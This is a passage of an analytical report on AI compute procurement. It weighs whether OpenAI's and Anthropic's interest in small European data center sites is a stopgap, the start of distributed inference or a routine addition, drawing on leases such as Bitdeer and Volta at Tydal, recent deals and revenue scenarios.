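It is also unclear how much of the $10 billion is for Tydal. The Energy Mag reports that Volta will provide only part of the service from there, while Bitdeer says that all 121 MW will serve the AI lab. Both can be true if Volta also uses other sites, but most or all of the money is probably for Tydal. Dividing the whole six-year contract by 121 MW gives $13.8 million per megawatt-year, which is already less than the $16.3 million or so that Nscale is charging at Monarch. If some of the money is for other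 sites, Anthropic is paying even less than that for Tydal, which would be surprising.

The lease is four to six times the size of the deals CNBC described, and Volta signed it well before CNBC's story. So Tydal is not one of those deals, unless somebody was discussing part of the campus separately. But the campus is made up of halls of about 20 to 30 MW. Volta's 121 MW is spread over four halls, or about 30 MW each if they are equal. Bitdeer is developing two more halls for the second half of 2027, with a combined 47 MW of facility power, or 23.5 MW each, and has not named a tenant for them.

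Bitdeer has another possible site at Molde, on Norway's west coast. In its second-quarter results, Bitdeer (2026) reports that 84 MW there is already used for cryptocurrency and that the company has begun assessing a conversion to AI. Based on the schedule at Tydal, Molde is very unlikely to be ready before the second half of 2027.

### How long the conversion takes

Bitdeer plans to hand over half of Volta's capacity on 31 December 2026 and the other half on 31 March 2027. If it meets those dates, the first 60 MW will be ready nine months after it hired the contractor, and the second 60 MW after a year. That is about as fast as Nebius's first 50 MW in New Jersey. Converting a former mine with plenty of power therefore still requires construction, but it takes much less time than building a gigawatt campus.

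The schedule for the whole campus has also lengthened. In March, TechNode Global reported that Bitdeer expected to finish the 180 MW conversion by December 2026. By August, Bitdeer was promising only 66.5 MW of facility power by that December, with the last 47 MW due in the second half of 2027. Bitdeer may always have intended to open the campus in stages.

In August Bitdeer still had about $500 million of construction spending left, or roughly $4 million per megawatt of IT capacity. That is less than half of what a typical powered shell costs, but it excludes what Bitdeer had already spent. The company reported $297.7 million of cash and $1.9 billion of borrowings at the end of March, according to The Energy Mag, so it planned to borrow more to finish the work.

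Anthropic may not be able to use the chips from the handover date, because Volta has to install and test them. If Volta can't start until the halls are ready, this could take until spring 2027. A summary of third-quarter results in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) still lists the lease but gives no news about construction. Viseth's article of 20 November describes the conversion as still under way.

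Anthropic's capacity at Monarch is due at the end of 2027, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic уклала рекордну угоду на $45 млрд для дата-центрів штучного інтелекту* (2026). Tydal will provide about a quarter as much capacity as the first Monarch building, but up to a year sooner, and it would still open first if it were delayed by a few months.

### A six-year customer and a 16-year lease

Anthropic has committed to only six years with Volta, but Volta can't leave its lease with Bitdeer without a fee until ten years have passed. If Anthropic leaves after six years and nobody replaces it, Volta will have to pay four more years of rent on an empty building. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout*, says any lender will ask about this risk first.

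The size of the risk follows from Bitdeer's terms. The rent and service payments rise by 3 percent a year and total $4.7 billion over 16 years:

first-year payment × (1.03¹⁶ − 1) ÷ 0.03 = $4.7 billion

The first year's payment is then about $233 million, and years seven to ten total about $1.2 billion. Banks are expected to provide letters of credit (promises to pay if Volta doesn't) worth about $1.3 billion, which would just cover those four years. Bitdeer hasn't explained how it arrived at that amount, so the match may be a coincidence. Bitdeer can end the lease if Volta doesn't get the letters of credit in time.

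Volta could also set aside part of Anthropic's payments to cover the empty years. If the whole $10 billion is for Tydal, rent for the first six years would take about $1.5 billion, and the chips and other equipment about $4.8 billion at Parekh's lower estimate. That would leave $3.7 billion for electricity, interest, staff and profit. The four empty years would use up about a third of that. Even if Anthropic leaves on schedule, the contract looks profitable, provided Volta can borrow cheaply and the equipment costs no more than Parekh's lower estimate.

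The different contract lengths suit both Anthropic and Bitdeer. A building and its grid connection can last for decades, while today's GPUs will be worth little in six years. Anthropic gets the chips for most of their useful life without paying for the building afterwards, and Bitdeer gets a lease long enough to borrow against. Volta makes money as the intermediary and, in exchange, takes the risk that nobody will want the building in 2033.

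Volta is a very new company to carry that risk. Two former executives of the investment company Brookfield founded it, and it was only seven months old in late August 2026. By then it had raised $300 million from investors including NVIDIA and Michael Dell, and JPMorgan was approaching lenders for $5 billion of debt, close to the estimated cost of the equipment for Tydal. Volta had also announced a $5 billion program with the Spanish investment firm Azora, but Stanciuc could not establish whether this was the same $5 billion.

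If the financing is late, the building could be ready before Anthropic has the chips to put in it. Tydal's opening date therefore depends on the financing as well as on Bitdeer's progress.

### Nscale's sites at Narvik and Glomfjord

Nscale, which will supply Anthropic from West Virginia, is also expanding two sites in northern Norway, Narvik and Glomfjord, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. Glomfjord, the smaller site, has about 30 MW and plans for 60 MW. Nscale uses it for its own cloud service. The site's size would suit a deal like those CNBC described, but no public report names OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer there.

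In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data center project in Narvik. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial company Aker planned to build 230 MW at first, with room for another 290 MW, and to install 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to be one of the first customers.

Microsoft has since become the main customer. It agreed in September 2025 to pay about $6.2 billion for five years of computing at Narvik, and in April 2026 it took over more capacity that had been meant for OpenAI. But InternetUA wrote in August, in a single sentence of an article about Anthropic, that OpenAI planned to use Nscale's Norwegian campus. This may just repeat the original announcement, or it could be accurate if OpenAI rents the capacity through Microsoft, whose cloud it already uses.

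OpenAI had already stepped back from its own projects in Britain and Norway when CNBC reported that it was looking for 20 to 30 MW in the Nordics. It may be searching to replace some of that capacity. If so, it would be doing this mainly because it had held back from committing to either project, rather than because construction was late.

### Whether data has to stay in Europe

European law rarely forces an AI company to process data in Europe, so the company can legally answer many European users' requests from a data center in Texas. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows companies to send personal data abroad if they provide certain safeguards. The EU also permits transfers to American companies that have joined an approved privacy framework.

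Norway and Iceland apply the GDPR as members of the European Economic Area, so moving data from Germany to Tydal doesn't count as sending it abroad. The UK is outside the area, but the EU accepts its privacy rules as adequate, so sending data there is about as convenient as sending it to the Nordic countries.

Banks, hospitals and government agencies often want a contract that keeps their data in a particular country or region, which can be more than the law requires. OpenAI began offering European data residency in February 2025 and a British option later that year. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's data centers in Europe. A European site wouldn't satisfy every customer, because American authorities can demand data that American companies hold overseas.

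OpenAI gave location as a reason for Stargate UK, saying the project would run its models in Britain for uses "where jurisdiction matters". Neither company has publicly given that reason for the September talks. Digi.no reported that the American customer at Tydal would sell AI services to Europe, which describes a market rather than a legal requirement.

If customers insist that their data be processed in Europe, an AI company can't make up for a shortage there with spare chips in America. Even 25 MW in Europe could then be valuable to a company with gigawatts elsewhere.

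### Agreements since September

Neither company appears to have announced a new agreement in the UK or the Nordic countries between 18 September and early December 2026. Evertiq's October article on Tydal describes the August lease. The second $45 billion contract that DCD reported Anthropic was discussing with Nscale would be far too large for Glomfjord. At Monarch's price, it would need about 460 MW, twice the capacity first planned for Narvik.

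Small deals may not become public. Leasing a building for 25 MW at Tydal's rate would cost about $60 million a year, and a company with $900.9 billion of commitments would not have to announce a lease that small. The landlord is more likely to disclose the lease, as Bitdeer did, but may not name the customer.

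## Temporary measure or lasting change: the evidence up to December 2026

No deal in the UK or the Nordic countries has been announced since September. The talks may have failed, they may still be going on, or the contracts may have been too small to publicize. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed elsewhere are better evidence of how much small sites matter to them.

The search has three plausible explanations. Small sites could be a stopgap until large campuses open. They could be the start of distributed inference, in which an AI company uses data centers in many places to answer requests. Or they could be a routine addition to a large and varied portfolio.

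### How many small sites would matter

A 25 MW site equals 1.3 percent of the capacity OpenAI reported for 2025 and 1.8 percent of Anthropic's. Both companies have grown since, so the current percentages are lower.

| Capacity to match | Size | Number of 25 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Anthropic's 2025 capacity | 140 MW | 6 |
| A tenth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity | 190 MW | 8 |
| Colossus 1 | More than 300 MW | At least 12 |
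| A tenth of the 5 GW projected for Anthropic in 2026 | 500 MW | 20 |
| First phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus | 800 MW | 32 |
| One gigawatt | 1,000 MW | 40 |
| Everything Anthropic is renting from SpaceX | Roughly 1,100 to 1,300 MW | 44 to 51 |

The SpaceX row is based on the assumption that the full fee of $3.1 billion a month pays for capacity at the June price of $29 million to $34 million per megawatt-year.

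Six sites could still be worth having during a shortage. If each opened a year before the alternative, Anthropic would gain about $2.6 billion at its second-quarter average. But about 20 deals seems a fair threshold for calling small sites an important part of either company's supply. At the price Anthropic is paying Nscale, 20 sites would cost about $8 billion a year, which would be easy to see in Anthropic's accounts.

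### The case for a stopgap

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, made the clearest argument for this view in an interview with Morningstar, though he did not mention small sites. He said that when a data center is late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere.

Anthropic treats its short-term compute as temporary, and Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would drop SpaceX first. But SpaceX could withdraw before the replacements are ready. A small site that opened in early 2027 could cover part of that gap, though replacing SpaceX would take dozens of them.

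The wait for new campuses could be long. OpenAI expects the first phase of its Ohio campus to rely largely on the local utility's existing equipment, but the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of commitments won't be enough. If demand outgrows each new campus, a company could keep renewing its temporary sites for years, making them a lasting change in practice.

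The main weakness of this explanation is that Anthropic has already found a large stopgap. In May it got more than 300 MW from SpaceX in a single agreement, which allowed it to raise customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Small sites make sense as a stopgap mainly when no other block of that size is available to rent.

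### The case for distributed inference

A small site can run complete copies of a model, and an AI company can send requests to whichever site has room. If inference overtakes training, as JLL expects, more of the industry's work will suit such sites. Small projects may also face less local opposition, and some of Ohio's new limits already exempt them.

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, comes closest to making this argument, but Crusoe sells small data centers. Baxtel's *Data Center News*, a trade tracker, describes the capacity in the September talks as "likely for inference workloads". That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI or Anthropic plans to build a network of small sites.

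An earlier Anthropic deal is better evidence. 赵, in *Anthropic 斥资150亿美元赴澳“圈地” 1.4GW 算力*, mentions a $1.8 billion agreement with Akamai, best known for delivering websites and video from servers close to users. At Nscale's price, that would pay for 25 MW for almost four and a half years. Akamai may charge much more or less, and the capacity could all be in one place, but the deal shows that Anthropic will sign contracts worth about as much as one for a small site.

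### The case for a routine addition

OpenAI said in September that it was building a diversified portfolio and judging each opportunity separately. Rolfes thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it has spread its compute among several suppliers.

According to Forlini, Anthropic also spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips in different clouds. The software makes extra sites easier to use and lets Anthropic add another supplier with less effort than a company that runs everything in one cloud would need.

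A small deal can also be the first stage of a larger one. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed with Tata's data center business to develop 100 MW in India, with an option to expand to 1 GW, according to Baxtel. At first, a 25 MW deal with an option to expand would look much like one that would stay small.

But this explanation is hard to disprove, because a varied portfolio can include almost any deal. It is useful only if it implies that small deals will remain a minor part of the total.

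### What the companies signed from September to December

| Date reported | Customer and supplier | Size or value | Place | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 September | Anthropic and Lambda | 350 MW, $35 billion | Texas | About six years, judging by the price |
| 14 September | Anthropic and Rum Group | $13.7 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| 16 September | Anthropic and Zerra DC | 2.16 GW | Queensland, Australia | Not reported |
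| By late October | Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $36 billion more than in late September | Not reported | Into 2029, with early exits possible |
| 16 November | OpenAI and TensorWave | 457 MW | Several US sites | Six years |

None of these is close to 25 MW. At Nscale's price, even the Rum Group agreement would buy about 140 MW for six years.

Anthropic's lease in Australia is the best evidence against assuming that inference will move to small sites. Reuters reported that Zerra DC, a developer from Singapore, will build the campus on farmland about 250 km west of Brisbane. Anthropic will use it mainly for inference, yet it will have as much capacity as 86 sites of 25 MW.

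The campus is to open in stages from 2027. Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026) reported that Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, had confirmed the deal, but it still needed approval from Australia's foreign investment regulator. Zerra will pay for the grid connection.

The lease seems to have come from a confidential tender that 赵 describes, in which Anthropic asked for at least 1.4 GW in Australia, with 1 GW running by the end of 2027. If work on the farmland began when the lease was reported, the developer would have about 15 months to reach 1 GW, compared with Epoch AI's median of 24 to 30 months. A delay is therefore likely if Anthropic kept the tender's deadline, and it could give Anthropic another reason to rent small sites. Anthropic chose a site of more than 2 GW despite that risk.

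The tender's estimated cost was $15 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the price of a powered shell, so the estimate probably excludes the chips.

OpenAI's November agreement with TensorWave is more ambiguous. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD hardware, will provide the 457 MW from several sites. Five sites would average about 90 MW each, much smaller than Abilene but three or four times the size CNBC reported. The first capacity is due in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028.

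TensorWave operates only 35 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). That is slightly more than one of the blocks in the September talks. OpenAI is relying on the company to grow to about 13 times its size in little more than a year, so the agreement carries much of the same risk of delay as a large campus. A company mainly worried about late construction would presumably have preferred existing capacity.

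The SpaceX extension fits the stopgap explanation best, but SpaceX supplies compute in blocks of hundreds of megawatts. Together, the agreements suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept several sites, new suppliers and short terms when they need to, but still prefer to get a large amount of capacity from each supplier.

Small contracts could be missing from the table because nobody announced them. Baxtel listed no signed deal of 20 to 30 MW up to early November, although it followed OpenAI's data centers closely enough to report an application to fill 72 acres of wetlands at OpenAI's Georgia campus. One or two deals could easily have gone unnoticed, but twenty probably would not have, especially with that many landlords eager to advertise a famous tenant.

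On this evidence, small sites look most like a routine addition. Individual sites could still plausibly be stopgaps, particularly in Europe, where larger blocks are scarce. There is little sign yet of a general move to distributed inference in small data centers.

### What happens if demand slows

All of this assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep needing more compute than they have. If demand slowed, short contracts would become more attractive because the companies could stop paying sooner, but they would also have less reason to rent extra sites at all.

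Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. It owes suppliers about $70 billion in the year after September, while at the end of June its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion in future payments. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has started offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimums over several years.

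Anthropic could also lose some existing revenue by enforcing its usage policy. It estimates that customers who violated the policy supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Cape Fear Advisors also calculate two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters. If growth continues to slow, the total is $81.7 billion. If it stays at the third quarter's rate, the total is $193.6 billion. The difference in compute is enormous. At the third quarter's $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, and Nscale's price per megawatt:

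($193.6 billion − $81.7 billion) ÷ 1.72 ÷ $16.3 million = about 4,000 MW

Anthropic can't know a year ahead whether it will need those 4 GW. Small contracts would let it add capacity in 25 MW steps as orders arrive, but only if the contracts are also short. If demand fell, Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments to the large cloud companies, so it would want to use that capacity first and drop everything else. With a ten-year lease on a small site, it would still owe the rent.

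**The fall in AI shares** may affect Anthropic mainly through its suppliers. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic has plenty of cash, about $131 billion in October by Mowshowitz's count, but many of its suppliers have to borrow before they can build. Anthropic warns that if their financing fails, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". For example, $34.9 billion of its agreement with Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building.

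Tighter credit therefore makes a small hall that already has power and chips more attractive than an unfinished campus, but it doesn't help small sites that still need financing. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had nearly closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would collapse. Musk is not a neutral source, because his company SpaceX competes with those neoclouds. Even so, an AI company choosing a small supplier now has to check the supplier's finances as carefully as its building.

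OpenAI's revenue growth is stagnating, according to a Fortune headline in early December. Its revenue may still be rising quickly, because a growth rate can level off while sales increase. If growth slows, OpenAI would have less reason to pay extra for an early start, and the capacity it has already signed for may be enough for longer. New small contracts would then be less attractive, though a short one would be safer than another 20-year lease.

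Customers can also switch between the two companies. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's weaker third quarter to complaints about its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Such switching could leave one company with idle chips and the other short of them, even if total demand stayed the same. Short contracts make it easier for a landlord to move capacity from one to the other.

**Anthropic's training delay** matters less. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It did so to improve security and alignment, not because it lacked customers. Anthropic can probably use some of the chips meant for that run to serve users in the meantime. If it has 2 GW of IT capacity, as Peterson assumes, and had reserved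 a tenth of it for the run, the delay would free as much capacity as eight 25 MW sites.

That makes a contract starting in December slightly less attractive but has almost no effect on one starting in spring 2027. A much longer delay would matter more, because Anthropic could then use training capacity for inference and would need fewer extra sites.

### What would count against each explanation

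One test of whether the small sites are a stopgap is how long the contracts last. If Anthropic or OpenAI signed for a site for ten years or more without a right to leave early, it would be hard to call that site temporary. The landlord's lease alone wouldn't show how long the AI company had committed, because a neocloud can act as an intermediary between them, as Volta does at Tydal. If OpenAI kept adding small sites in 2028, after the first Ohio buildings had opened on time with capacity to spare, that would also suggest it wanted them for some reason other than as a stopgap.

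Distributed inference would look less likely if both companies expanded their inference capacity by several gigawatts in 2027 and put nearly all of it on large campuses like the one in Queensland. A few small sites for customers who need their data kept in a particular country wouldn't change this, because those customers would need local capacity anyway.

The routine explanation would fail if either company signed about 20 small deals within a year. A large order for identical modules for many towns would count against it even sooner, because a company that had just happened to find a few convenient data halls would not need a standard design.
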